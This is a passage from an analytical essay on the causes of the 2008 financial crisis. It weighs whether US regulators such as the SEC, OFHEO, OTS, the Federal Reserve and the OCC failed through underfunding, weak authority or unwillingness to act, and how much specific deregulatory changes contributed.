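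A companion audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General describes a clearer shortage of staff. Another programme collected financial reports from 146 broker-dealers that belonged to larger groups, so that the SEC would notice if trouble elsewhere in a group threatened the broker-dealer. One full-time specialist and one part-time accountant ran it, too few people to do the job properly. They read the filings of only six firms in detail, and nearly a third of the 146 failed to file what the rules required. But the programme's rules had been "temporary" since 1992, and the SEC had not finished them by 2008, six years after an earlier audit recommended that it do so. Lack of money is unlikely to have been the only obstacle for 16 years.

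### OFHEO, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

OFHEO comes closest to the popular picture of an agency that Congress kept weak to please an industry. It was part of HUD, the housing department, whose *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates* describes it as "not funded with taxpayer dollars". Congress could therefore underfund the agency without saving taxpayers any money. In the mid-1990s its director, Aida Alvarez, asked for $857,000 on top of a $15 million budget to hire experienced analysts and examiners. American Banker, a trade newspaper, reported that members of Congress had balked at the same request before.

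Some legislators wanted to give OFHEO more money. A statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after Freddie Mac's sudden change of management in 2003 described OFHEO as "underfunded, understaffed" and unable to oversee Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fully. In 2004 the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, Michael Oxley, and its senior Democrat, Barney Frank, asked for $59.2 million for OFHEO for 2005. Inman (2004), a property news service, reported that this was 48% more than the $39.9 million OFHEO had in 2004.

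Fannie Mae was meanwhile trying to use the yearly budget against its regulator, OFHEO. After a two-year examination of the company's accounts, OFHEO (2006) reported that senior executives had sent lobbyists to Congress to get HUD's inspector general to investigate OFHEO's handling of the examination, and to insert a clause in a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's money until it had a new director. According to the finance magazine CFO (2006), OFHEO also reported that Senator Kit Bond, who chaired the subcommittee that handled HUD's budget, had twice asked for such an investigation in 2004.

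OFHEO was describing an attack on itself, so it was not a neutral source. The attack also failed to shrink the agency, whose budget reached $60 million by 2007. But the episode shows that Fannie Mae's executives saw the yearly appropriation as a way to put pressure on their regulator. They could also afford the fight. The company's chairman, Franklin Raines, received over $90 million between 1998 and 2003, or more than $15 million a year, as much as OFHEO's annual budget in the mid-1990s.

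Even the larger budget went more to old scandals than to new risks. National Mortgage News reported that Senate appropriators wanted to reserve 60% of it for auditors and audit support, which OFHEO said could harm its other work. In the 2007 fiscal year, a stopgap law froze the budget at $60 million, and OFHEO faced a $7.5 million shortfall. Congress eventually added $6.1 million for legal costs. National Mortgage News found that by then, cases against former executives of the two companies had cost over $16 million, about a quarter of OFHEO's money for the year.

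OFHEO's authority was weaker than that of a bank regulator, though its own statements about this conflict. Its *Overview of the Safety and Soundness Regulation* describes "broad enforcement powers" to correct any deficiency. When asking Congress for a new law, however, OFHEO said there was "no doubt" that it did not have all the powers of a bank regulator. These statements can both be true, because OFHEO could punish a company that broke its capital rules, but Congress had set the minimum capital requirement in the 1992 law that created the agency. That minimum was very low, and the Commission called Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "the kings of leverage".

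OFHEO was willing to act, at least on accounting. Its examination found that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by about $10.6 billion. OFHEO and the SEC imposed a $400 million penalty, and OFHEO's director accepted a recommendation to limit the company's growth. But bad mortgages, not false accounts, ruined Fannie Mae in 2008. The Commission found that the company had bought more risky loans as the housing market was peaking. OFHEO had known for years that this was possible. One of its early budget requests, in a HUD document, mentioned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's entry into the subprime market, which served borrowers with poor credit.

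OFHEO is the only one of the five agencies where too little money from Congress and a lack of powers both did real harm. More money alone would probably not have saved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because the rule OFHEO enforced would still have allowed them to hold far too little capital.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed. Investigators later criticised it more harshly than any other regulator, largely because of Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the biggest bank failure in American history.

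The main evidence comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, Tom Coburn, agreed on the findings, which therefore avoid the party split that weakens the Commission's verdict. The investigators found that OTS examiners had identified serious problems at Washington Mutual every year from 2004 to 2008. The examiners objected to the thrift's lending practices, risk management and property appraisals, and to the securities it sold. Each time, the thrift promised to improve but failed to. The OTS took no enforcement action until Washington Mutual was losing billions of dollars.

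Underfunding does not easily explain this record. The OTS had been losing staff, and a better-staffed agency might have caught more elsewhere. At Washington Mutual, though, examiners found and recorded the problems for five years. In the simple formula for an expected penalty, the chance of finding a problem was close to 100% and the chance of acting on it was close to zero, so more examiners would have produced more complaints but little more enforcement.

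The OTS also had the authority to act, since it supervised Washington Mutual and could have issued formal orders. The FDIC, which insured about $188 billion of the thrift's deposits, wanted to look more closely, but the OTS resisted and sometimes obstructed FDIC examiners. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* described the dispute as a turf war.

One possible reason is the OTS's reliance on Washington Mutual's fees, rather than a shortage of money. Those fees supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, more than any other institution's, according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. If the fees funded staff in the same proportion, they paid for about 120 to 145 of the agency's 974 jobs in 2007. Levin called this reliance a clear conflict of interest. The conflict could exist without proof that an official spared the thrift to keep its fees, and it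 would be surprising if anyone had written down that motive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did find that the OTS habitually treated banks as "constituents", and that examiners had lost heart because their superiors would not back them.

The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General examined the same subject in their 2010 *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank*. Rooney (2010) reported in *WaMu's risky lending led to failure, regulators say* that they concluded the thrift failed mainly because its management pursued a high-risk lending strategy, and that they faulted the OTS for not restraining it. They also criticised the FDIC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

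A 1991 law was meant to prevent such delays by requiring regulators to intervene once a bank's capital fell below set levels. Washington Mutual's reported capital stayed above those levels until the end, so the law never required regulators to intervene. Because capital falls only after losses appear in the accounts, examiners needed to act earlier, on their own judgement, but the OTS's leaders were reluctant to let them.

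### IndyMac and Countrywide

IndyMac, a California thrift that specialised in loans without full proof of income, failed in July 2008. Treasury's inspector general later found that a senior OTS official had let IndyMac include in its March accounts $18 million that it received in May. This made the failing thrift look healthier than it was, keeping it officially "well capitalised" for a little longer.

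Countrywide is weaker evidence against the OTS than the agency's critics usually suggest. In March 2007 the company exchanged its bank's national charter for a thrift charter, which put it under the OTS's supervision. The move looks suspicious because the OTS was famously gentle, but a thrift charter is also a natural choice for a mortgage company, since thrifts must keep most of their assets in mortgages. More importantly, Countrywide had by then already made most of the loans that ruined it, while the OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised its parent company. The change of charter is some evidence of what Countrywide wanted, but the OTS can't have caused losses on loans made before it took over.

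### Why the Federal Reserve waited

The Federal Reserve funds itself from its own income, so Congress could not have underfunded it. It also had the most useful power of any agency involved. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) let it ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, including the independent mortgage companies that no federal bank examiner visited. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Fed's failure to set sensible lending standards "the prime example" of officials ignoring warnings.

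In 2001 the Federal Reserve did extend HOEPA's special protections to somewhat cheaper loans. Lenders adjusted their interest rates and fees to stay just below the new thresholds, and the protections covered about 1% of subprime loans. The Federal Reserve did not adopt a broad rule requiring lenders to check whether subprime borrowers could repay until July 2008, after most subprime lenders had gone out of business.

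The Federal Reserve delayed partly because Alan Greenspan, its chairman until 2006, believed that lenders would avoid reckless loans to protect their own shareholders. In October 2008 he told a House committee that he had been wrong about this. Fed officials also worried that a broad ban would catch honest lenders and cut off credit to poorer borrowers, so they preferred to judge practices case by case. That worry was reasonable in 2001, when many subprime borrowers were getting their first chance to own a home, but less so by 2005, when lenders often didn't check borrowers' incomes.

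Consumer protection also ranked low inside a central bank. Barth and colleagues call it "third fiddle" to setting interest rates and supervising banks. Senior officials misjudged the stakes too. In the summer of 2007 Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, was still assuring the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would stay contained. Officials will act less urgently on bad mortgages if they expect them to hurt only some families and not to threaten the banking system.

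That misjudgement probably did not come from a lack of expertise that a bigger budget could have fixed. The Federal Reserve employed hundreds of economists, and according to Barth and colleagues, its internal documents show that it knew by 2004 of growing problems with subprime-related assets. They also say that the Fed did nothing in response to an FBI report on mortgage fraud that year.

Regulators' funding would have mattered more if the Federal Reserve had issued a strict mortgage rule. The Fed could write a rule for independent mortgage companies, but the Federal Trade Commission and the states would have had to enforce it, and they had few staff to do so. A strict rule in 2004 would therefore have worked less well than the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission implies, though it would still have given borrowers grounds to sue and mortgage buyers a reason to avoid the worst loans.

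Barth and colleagues' second example is the guarantees that AIG sold. In 1996 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank could hold less capital against a risky security if it bought this kind of guarantee from a highly rated firm. By 2007 AIG had guaranteed about $500 billion of assets, and had roughly $100 billion of capital to support these guarantees and all its insurance. The Federal Reserve could have reduced the danger without any power over AIG, by no longer letting American banks hold less capital on the strength of AIG's guarantees. It left the policy alone, even though Timothy Geithner, who then ran its New York branch, was worrying about such contracts in 2004.

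This is a good argument about authority, but that authority would have changed less than one might expect from AIG's $500 billion in guarantees. Most of them went to European banks, which followed European capital rules. The Federal Reserve could have discouraged American banks from relying on AIG, but it couldn't have ended the business.

### The OCC and the largest national banks

The OCC supervised the biggest national banks, including Citibank, Bank of America and Wachovia. The official record on it is thinner than on the other four agencies, partly because an inspector general has to review a bank's supervision only if the bank fails and costs the deposit insurance fund a lot of money. Citibank's parent, Citigroup, survived with huge government support, and Wachovia found a buyer, so neither bank triggered the kind of review that exposed the OTS.

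The limited evidence suggests that a lack of money or authority was not the OCC's problem. The agency had kept its staff numbers steady and had power over every part of a national bank's business. Its rulings that state lending laws did not apply to national banks show that it could act forcefully when it wanted to. The Commission named Citigroup as one of its three main examples of unused regulatory power, writing that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York "and other regulators" could have restrained the bank.

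Here too, examiners had seen part of the problem. In January 2005 the OCC warned Citigroup that it had put profit ahead of risk management in the business that created complex mortgage securities. The bank kept expanding that business for two more years. Its chief executive later told the Commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". If the bank's own head would not have noticed the holding, examiners might be excused for missing its size, but not for failing to follow up the OCC's own warning.

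The OCC, like the OTS, could lose fees when a bank changed its charter. Greenspan approved of banks' freedom to switch regulators, saying in testimony quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it "provides a limit on the arbitrary position or excessively rigid posture" of any regulator. But it also limited firm supervision. No inquiry showed that fear of losing Citibank made the OCC timid, and the OCC's failure to follow up is weaker evidence about motive than the OTS's five years of unanswered complaints.

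### The case that regulators simply chose not to act

The Commission's majority generalised from such cases and concluded that regulators had ample power and did not use it. It blamed a lack of political will, in a climate of opinion that discouraged intervention, and noted that regulators kept rating firms as safe and sound until just before the firms collapsed.

Barth and colleagues go further, finding "little to no evidence" that a shortage of resources or authority made it hard for officials to spot or contain the risks. They also don't accept that agencies failed because they didn't share information. The bank regulators had belonged to a joint council since 1979, and the danger was easy to see, since property loans and securities made up almost half the assets of insured banks and thrifts. They argue that the reforms after 2008 gave more power to the same agencies that had failed to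 use the power they already had. They would prefer an independent group of financial experts to evaluate the regulators continually and report to the public.

According to the FDIC's reviews of failed banks, examiners had identified the fatal problems years earlier in about 80% of the failures. In about 95% of the cases where examiners found serious weaknesses, the agency did not act promptly to correct them.

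The conclusion is too sweeping, as one of their own examples shows. They complain that the SEC had only seven people to examine the investment banks' parent companies, which is a shortage of resources by any ordinary definition. They answer that the SEC "chose not to devote the resources", and the staffing figures support them. But a shortage that an agency's leaders create still leaves inspections undone. It calls for a remedy such as a law that reserves money or staff for a particular task, rather than a larger total budget.

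They also chose cases that suit their argument. Their American examples are the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FDIC. They leave out OFHEO and the CFTC, the two agencies with the strongest claim that Congress underfunded them.

### Scoring the five cases

| Agency | Authority | Resources | Will to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC (investment banks) | Partial: firms could leave the programme | Very low, mainly by the SEC's own choice | Weak: monitors saw risks and did not press the firms |
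| OFHEO | Weak: Congress set a low capital requirement | Low for years, by Congress's choice | Strong on accounting, less clear on risky mortgages |
| OTS | Strong | Enough to find the problems at Washington Mutual | Very weak |
| Federal Reserve | Strong over mortgage lending | Ample for writing rules | Weak until 2008 |
| OCC | Strong | Steady | Probably weak, on limited evidence |

These scores are judgements, and the evidence that inquiries collect makes some of the three columns easier to fill than others. Investigators can find an examiner's written warning that a superior ignored, but if the agency had no examiner to send, nobody wrote a warning. Inquiries based on files will therefore find a lack of will more easily than a lack of staff. Many of these investigators also worked for Congress, which had less reason to look for mistakes in the budgets it had set than in the agencies'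 decisions.

Studying only failed banks also distorts how often examiners seem to act on their warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 banks fail, and examiners had warned about 80 of them, the same share that the FDIC found. Suppose they had also warned about 270 of the 900 survivors, so that only 23% of their 350 warnings were about banks that went on to fail. If they acted promptly on only 4 of the 80 that failed, but saved 100 of the survivors by forcing them to change, they acted on 104 of the 350 warnings, or 30%. A review of the failed banks alone would put the figure at 5%. The numbers for the surviving banks are invented, but without real ones the FDIC's 95% can't show how often its examiners gave in.

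Greenspan told the Commission, in a related defence, that regulators "cannot identify the timing of a crisis" or predict where it will start, according to the magazine Worth. He was right about timing, and it is easy to pick out the one accurate warning in a file after the bank has failed. But a supervisor can object to a lender that isn't checking its borrowers' incomes without knowing when house prices will fall. The difficulty of prediction is a good excuse for the SEC's failure to imagine that lenders would refuse safe collateral, but a poor one for the OTS, because its own examiners had told it what was wrong with Washington Mutual year after year, while there was still time to make the thrift stop.

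## Which rules were loosened, and whether it mattered

The agencies' files show that regulators left powers unused, but Congress and the agencies had also given some powers up. People who blame deregulation for the crisis often cite four changes: a 1999 banking law, a 2000 derivatives law, and two 2004 rules, one from the SEC and one from the OCC. The fullest case against blaming these changes is Mahoney's 2018 law review article, *Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis*, which argues that almost everything the failed firms did had been legal for decades. Mahoney is convincing about the 1999 law and mostly right about the SEC's rule, but too confident about derivatives. His article has no section on the OCC's rule, which has the strongest evidence of harm.

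### The end of Glass-Steagall

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 repealed part of the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era law that separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell and trade securities. Critics such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the repeal brought investment banks' risk-taking into commercial banks. In 2016 both major parties' platforms called for bringing Glass-Steagall back.

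The repeal was narrower than many people think. It let a bank belong to the same corporate group as a firm whose main business was underwriting, which means selling new securities to investors. It left in place the section that limited which securities a bank itself could own and the ban on securities firms taking deposits. Banks had been buying mortgage securities since about 1970, and in 1984 Congress expressly allowed them to buy highly rated ones from private issuers.

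Even the ban on shared ownership had weakened. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' sister companies underwrite private mortgage securities, as long as this and similar business brought in no more than 10% of the sister company's revenue. It later raised the limit to 25%. By 1998 J.P. Morgan, Chase Manhattan and Bank of America were among the fifteen largest underwriters in the country.

The failures of 2008 don't fit the theory well either. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch were independent investment banks, which Glass-Steagall had always allowed. Citigroup did combine commercial and investment banking, but Mahoney traces its troubles mainly to loans and highly rated securities that Citibank could have held under the old law. Citibank's reserve for bad loans rose from $5.2 billion at the end of 2006 to $18.2 billion two years later.

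But Citibank may have held so many mortgage securities to help Citigroup's underwriters, in which case a Citibank separate from them would have bought fewer. Mahoney answers that underwriters didn't need to push these securities because investors were desperate for ones that looked safe. That explains why outsiders bought them, but not why Citigroup, which created many of them, kept so many for itself.

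The 1999 law may have done more harm by letting the parent companies of investment banks choose whether the SEC supervised them. Cox blamed this gap in the SEC's authority after Bear Stearns collapsed.

### Derivatives and AIG

There is a stronger case that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 mattered. In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, Stout (2011) called it the main cause of the crisis and said that she and others had foreseen the danger.

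Her argument starts from the premise that a derivative is a bet on a future event. A bondholder can use one as insurance by buying a credit default swap, which means paying a fee to someone who promises to cover the loss if the bond defaults. Someone who doesn't own the bond can buy the same contract purely to gamble. Courts traditionally refused to enforce derivatives bought to gamble, so speculators moved to organised exchanges, where a clearinghouse guaranteed payment. Federal law later banned futures trading outside the exchanges, at first for farm products and from 1974 for almost everything.

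Regulators and Congress then relaxed this system in stages. In 1989 the CFTC announced that it would not regulate most swaps. In 1992 Congress let it grant formal exemptions and overrode state gambling laws, and the CFTC exempted most swaps the next year. Brooksley Born, who had headed the agency since 1996, asked publicly in 1998 whether it should tighten its approach. Congress restricted the agency's power to write tighter rules, and the 2000 law then removed most derivatives between large institutions from its authority.

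Stout relies heavily on the growth in privately traded derivatives that followed. Their face value rose from about $88 trillion at the end of 1999 to more than $670 trillion in 2008. She argues that derivatives multiplied the losses on subprime mortgages, because those mortgages came to only $1.3 trillion, too little to explain the scale of the crisis even if every one had become worthless.

Stout's figures are weaker evidence than they look. She also cites an official estimate of $12.1 trillion for 1994. If the two series are comparable, the market grew about sevenfold in the five or six years before the law and less than eightfold in the eight and a half years after it, so growth slowed after the law passed. Stout could fairly blame the earlier growth on the CFTC's 1993 exemption, but that would mean the agency's own decision mattered at least as much as the act of Congress.

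The claim that derivatives multiply losses also needs qualifying, because one party's loss is another's gain. If four people each sell protection on the same $100,000 bond and it becomes worthless, the sellers lose $400,000 and the buyers gain the same amount. Derivatives threaten the financial system when the losses fall on a firm that can't pay, or when nobody knows which firm that is. Their face values can be misleading. When Lehman went bankrupt, the main clearing company had recorded $72 billion of swaps on Lehman's debt, but after it cancelled out the offsetting contracts, only $5.2 billion changed hands.

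Mahoney goes further and says that the 2000 law mostly confirmed what was already true. If a banker had asked a lawyer in the mid-1990s which rules applied to a credit default swap, he says, only one answer would have been different after 2000. Asked whether a misleading statement could break the commodities law's ban on fraud, the lawyer would have said "probably not" before the law and "no" after it. Mahoney also doubts that the CFTC would have prevented the growth of these swaps, because Born's 1998 paper didn't propose a radical overhaul.

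AIG is the hardest case for Mahoney, because it sold protection through swaps without buying any to offset it. He argues that tighter rules would still have made little difference, because almost everyone believed the securities AIG guaranteed were safe. A clearinghouse would have asked for a small deposit, and an insurance regulator would not have worried much. AIG also lent out its insurance companies' securities and put the cash it received into mortgage investments, and he says it lost more that way than on its swaps.

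The bond insurers Ambac and MBIA partly support Mahoney's argument, because they guaranteed mortgage-related securities even though they were regulated as insurers. But they didn't depend on short-term funding as banks did, and Ambac's parent company did not file for bankruptcy until 2010. If AIG had sold ordinary insurance policies, its customers would have had no right to demand collateral when prices fell. AIG might have lost as much, but over years rather than days, which matters a great deal in a panic. Mahoney's conclusion that the crisis would have gone much the same way seems too strong.

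AIG also fits poorly with Stout's argument, which is about gambling. Most of AIG's guarantees went to European banks that were insuring things they owned, and the old courts had no objection to that kind of hedging. However, the guarantees that ruined AIG were the smaller group tied to mortgages. Its problem was closer to a failure of insurance regulation, since it was selling something very like insurance without setting aside an insurer's reserves.

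The 2000 law took a real power away from the CFTC, but the agency was in a poor position to use it. Greenspan and Treasury secretary Robert Rubin opposed Born's plans, and the agency's staff was shrinking while the markets it already oversaw grew.

### The SEC's capital rule and the leverage that didn't jump

The big investment banks were never subject to a leverage limit of 12 to 1, so the SEC's 2004 rule did not free them from one. After Lehman failed, the *New York Times* wrongly reported that the rule had "unleashed" the banks. Stiglitz and another prominent economist, Alan Blinder, repeated a more specific version, saying that the rule let the banks' leverage rise from 12 to 1 to 30 or even 40 to 1.

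The SEC's older rule applied only to broker-dealers, not their parent companies, and offered two ways to measure capital. One capped a broker-dealer's debts at 15 times its capital, with a warning to examiners at 12 times, the source of the famous 12-to-1 figure. The largest firms used the other, which required capital equal to at least 2% of certain sums connected with customers' accounts. The 2004 rule kept the required ratios but let firms use their own mathematical models to decide how far to mark down risky assets when calculating their capital.

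Mahoney also calculated the parent companies' leverage from their balance sheets. The average fell from 39 to 1 in 1988 to 29 to 1 in 2006, despite a modest rise from 2003. The investment banks were therefore dangerously indebted long before 2004.

But his figures stop in 2006, and Bear Stearns had reached about 33 to 1 by the time it collapsed. They also describe parent companies, so they can't show whether the new models let the broker-dealers hold less capital. It is still hard to call the rule a repeal, since it gave the SEC its first regular view of the parent companies' risks. A fairer complaint is that the SEC should have set a firm limit on the parents' borrowing while the firms wanted something from it.

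### National banks and state mortgage laws

The OCC's rules of January 2004 removed restrictions that states had recently imposed. HOEPA, the federal law against abusive mortgages, covered very few loans. North Carolina passed a much broader law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws. These laws restricted features such as prepayment penalties (charges for paying off a loan early), and some required lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

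GAO's *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006) describes two OCC rules. One dealt with which state laws applied to national banks. The other set out the agency's view of its authority to inspect and supervise those banks and the subsidiaries through which many of them made loans. This was preemption, meaning that federal rules overrode state law. The OTS had already freed thrifts from state lending laws in 1996.

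Lawyers disagreed about how much the OCC's rules changed. Cayne and Perkins (2004), in *National Bank Act Preemption*, argued that the OCC had only clarified existing law and posed no threat to consumers. Two months after the rules took effect, the law professor Arthur Wilmarth told a Senate committee that the OCC had deliberately written them to displace state law on a sweeping scale (Wilmarth, 2004). Lenders seem to have agreed with him. New Century, a large subprime lender that stayed under state law, warned investors that national banks might "capture market share from us".

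Because the OCC's rules freed some lenders and not others, economists could compare the two groups. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, studied almost seven million mortgages that lenders had sold to investors, about half of them in states with strong laws. The basic calculation was:

*effect = (change at national banks) − (change at other lenders in the same county and month)*

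The economists found that the share of loans with prepayment penalties rose about 15 percentage points more at national banks than at other lenders, in a sample where roughly 30% of loans had such a penalty. For example, if the share had risen from 20% to 40% at national banks and from 30% to 35% at other lenders, the estimated effect would be 20 − 5, or 15 points. A penalty makes a risky loan more dangerous because it traps borrowers who were planning to refinance before their payments jumped. Earlier research had found that refinancing loans with a penalty were about 20% more likely to end in foreclosure.

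Two further results make it more likely that the OCC's rules caused the change. National banks made about 10 points more loans of a kind that state law would have forbidden, but fewer interest-only loans, which the state laws had not restricted. If national banks had become more willing to take risks in general, they would probably have made more of both.

National banks also seemed to be lending to much weaker borrowers, whose credit scores fell by about 41 points relative to those of other lenders' customers. When the economists added states without strong laws as a second comparison, the relative decline shrank to about 10 points, so most of it had some other cause. The increase in prepayment penalties also shrank but didn't disappear.

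The competitors' response may have been as important. Where national banks had a large share of the market, other lenders began making more adjustable-rate loans and more loans that let borrowers delay repaying the principal. In the draft, these lenders' mortgages also became 3.5% more likely to default in the more competitive counties. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps the findings on prepayment penalties and on rivals' riskier lending, and adds that rivals attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. If rivals were reacting to the OCC's rules, they were not a clean comparison group, and the simple calculation may understate the total harm.

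*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) tracked defaults on about 1.1 million loans made between 2002 and 2006 through the worst of the foreclosures, from December 2006 to December 2008. It compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strong laws, adjusting for borrowers' credit records and local house prices. In states with strong laws, the national banks' loans became more likely to default after the OCC acted. Among refinancing loans, which the state laws restricted most, the increase was often larger at national banks than at independent companies, which were still bound by those laws.

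The study includes a loan from 2002 only if it was still outstanding in December 2006, so it misses early loans that had already failed or been paid off. This may make the early loans look unusually good or bad, but the same filter applied to both kinds of lender, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

The OCC's rules probably made lending worse, but they can't account for the whole boom. National banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007 in the states whose stricter laws had bound them before the OCC overrode those laws, according to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group. So other lenders still made four-fifths of those loans. Florida, Nevada and Arizona had some of the country's worst housing crashes, but by Ding and colleagues' count, none of them had a strong state law for the OCC to override.

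Preemption also made the shortage of supervisors worse. The OCC took the position that state officials could no longer police national banks' lending, and it became solely responsible for a larger amount of risky mortgage lending with hardly any extra staff. The Supreme Court later held that states could still enforce their laws against those banks in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* explains.

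### The opposite charge

In his separate dissent from the Commission's report, Wallison argued that the government had caused the crisis by promoting bad loans. A 1992 law let the housing department set targets for the share of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's business that served people with low and moderate incomes. The department raised the main target from 30% to 56% by 2008. Wallison counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, half of all mortgages in the country, and said that government agencies, or firms meeting government requirements, were responsible for about 19 million of them.

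Some of this is well founded. Mahoney writes that few people dispute that official encouragement of lending to poorer households helped the subprime market grow, though they disagree about how much. The Community Reinvestment Act presses banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. A study cited by Di Maggio and colleagues found that banks lent about 5% more around the time of their examinations under the act, and that those loans defaulted more often.

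But Wallison's total depends on a very broad definition of a risky mortgage. The Commission's majority found that, among borrowers with weak credit scores (below 660), about 6% of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's loans were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28% of the loans that Wall Street had packaged. It also found that only 6% of high-cost loans had any connection to the Community Reinvestment Act, and the three other Republicans agreed that the act was not a significant cause. Research that Di Maggio and colleagues cite found that the most complicated mortgages were popular with high earners buying expensive houses, whom housing policy wasn't trying to help. American housing targets also can't explain the housing bubbles in other countries.

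Kling's argument about capital rules is stronger. Under the international Basel I standards, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Mortgages counted at half their value, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages. From 2002, American regulators let the highest-rated private mortgage securities count at a fifth of their value, which reduced the requirement to $1.60 per $100. With the same capital, a bank could hold two and a half times as much in these securities as in mortgages.

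Mahoney notes that banks' holdings of mortgage-related securities rose steadily after this change. He argues that officials will always misjudge some risks, and that every bank then has the same reason to buy assets whose risks officials have underestimated. As a result, a mistake that might have ruined a few banks spreads to all of them.

In the regulators' defence, a senior mortgage security should be safer than the loans behind it, because other investors take the first losses. Private rating agencies and bankers made the same mistake as the regulators, and firms outside the bank capital rules, such as AIG and the hedge funds, took the same risks. Both political camps can cite this example, because the regulators wrote a detailed rule that distorted the market by lowering a requirement.

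### Repeal, or failure to keep up

Much of the disagreement is over whether "deregulation" means only removing a restriction or also declining to extend old rules to new business. The four changes look very different under the two definitions.

| Change | What it removed | What stayed outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 banking law | The ban on banks and large underwriters sharing an owner | The parent companies of investment banks |
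| 2000 derivatives law | The CFTC's power to reverse its own exemptions | Most credit default swaps |
| SEC rule, 2004 | A fixed formula for marking down broker-dealers' assets | The parent companies' total borrowing |
| OCC rules, 2004 | State mortgage laws, for national banks | Risky lending in states with weak laws |

Mahoney uses the narrow meaning. He writes that calling the SEC's rule deregulatory because it could have gone further "stretches the English language to the breaking point". The political scientist John Cioffi uses a very wide meaning. His *After the fall* traces the crisis to the least regulated parts of American finance, including subprime lenders, rating agencies and hedge funds, and argues that effective regulation at any point between the home loan and the investor could have prevented or at least limited the damage. Both men can be right, because much of what would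 have stopped the crisis is in the right-hand column of the table and little of it is in the middle column.

Mahoney's definition of deregulation is too narrow for the derivatives law. An agency that has exempted a market can reverse that decision if the market becomes dangerous, but after 2000 the CFTC couldn't. Cioffi's definition is too wide because it also counts the Federal Reserve's refusal to use its existing power over mortgage lending. Calling that refusal deregulation would wrongly suggest that the Fed lacked the power to act.

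Some economists look further back, to when the government capped the interest banks could pay depositors. On Mahoney's figures, about five American banks a year failed from 1946 to 1979, and 207 a year from 1980, when Congress began lifting the caps, to 1993. He blames inflation, which pushed the rates banks had to pay above what they earned on old loans, and drew savers away to funds that the caps didn't cover. Failures fell back to five a year between 1994 and 2007, when the caps were gone. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that lifting the caps had made banks fragile, though by the end of that period many banks were building up the mortgage holdings that would later ruin them.

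The two meanings also call for different remedies. Congress could reverse a repeal by passing the old law again, but restoring Glass-Steagall would not have limited Lehman's borrowing or made AIG set aside reserves. Keeping rules up to date requires an agency with authority over new products and staff who understand them. Congress removed that authority for derivatives while the CFTC was losing staff.

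## Whether more supervision makes banks safer

We can't tell from agency files and staffing tables what more examiners would have achieved before 2008, so economists have tried to measure the effect of supervision by studying banks whose supervision changed for reasons unrelated to their health. Most conclude that closer supervision makes a bank take less risk. The evidence is good for thrifts and small banks but much thinner for the giant firms that mattered most in 2008.

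### Why examiners gather at failing banks

Comparing banks that examiners visit often with banks they rarely visit can make supervision look harmful, because examiners spend more time at banks that are close to failing. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of more than 200,000 American bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. On average, an examination began 415 days after the previous one and lasted 31 days. In the last year before a bank failed, the average gap was 177 days and the average examination lasted 51. Examinations therefore took up about 105 days a year at a bank about to fail and 27 at a typical one.

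Examiners visit troubled banks more often, so visits can look harmful even when they help. Suppose 100 shaky banks get two visits a year and 900 sound banks get one. With only one visit, 15 of the shaky banks would fail, but the second visit reduces that to ten. Nine of the sound banks also fail. The shaky banks therefore fail at ten times the rate of the sound ones (10% versus 1%), even though the extra visits cut their failures by a third.

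The bias can also make supervision look more useful than it is. Manela (2018), in comments on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, noted that a bad economy could have this effect by increasing risk and reducing supervision at the same time. Banks that choose a charter to get a gentle supervisor also make cause and effect harder to separate, because their risk-taking may have come before the gentle supervision.

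### Too few examiners for the savings and loans

The best evidence comes from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations took deposits and made fixed-rate home loans. The jump in interest rates around 1980 hurt them badly, and by the end of 1982, 415 of the 3,287 federally insured associations were insolvent, not counting intangible assets such as goodwill.

Congress tried to rescue the industry by letting it enter new lines of business, including lending property developers the full appraised value of a project. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the associations, cut their required capital from 5% to 3% of insured deposits. Their assets then grew by 56% in three years.

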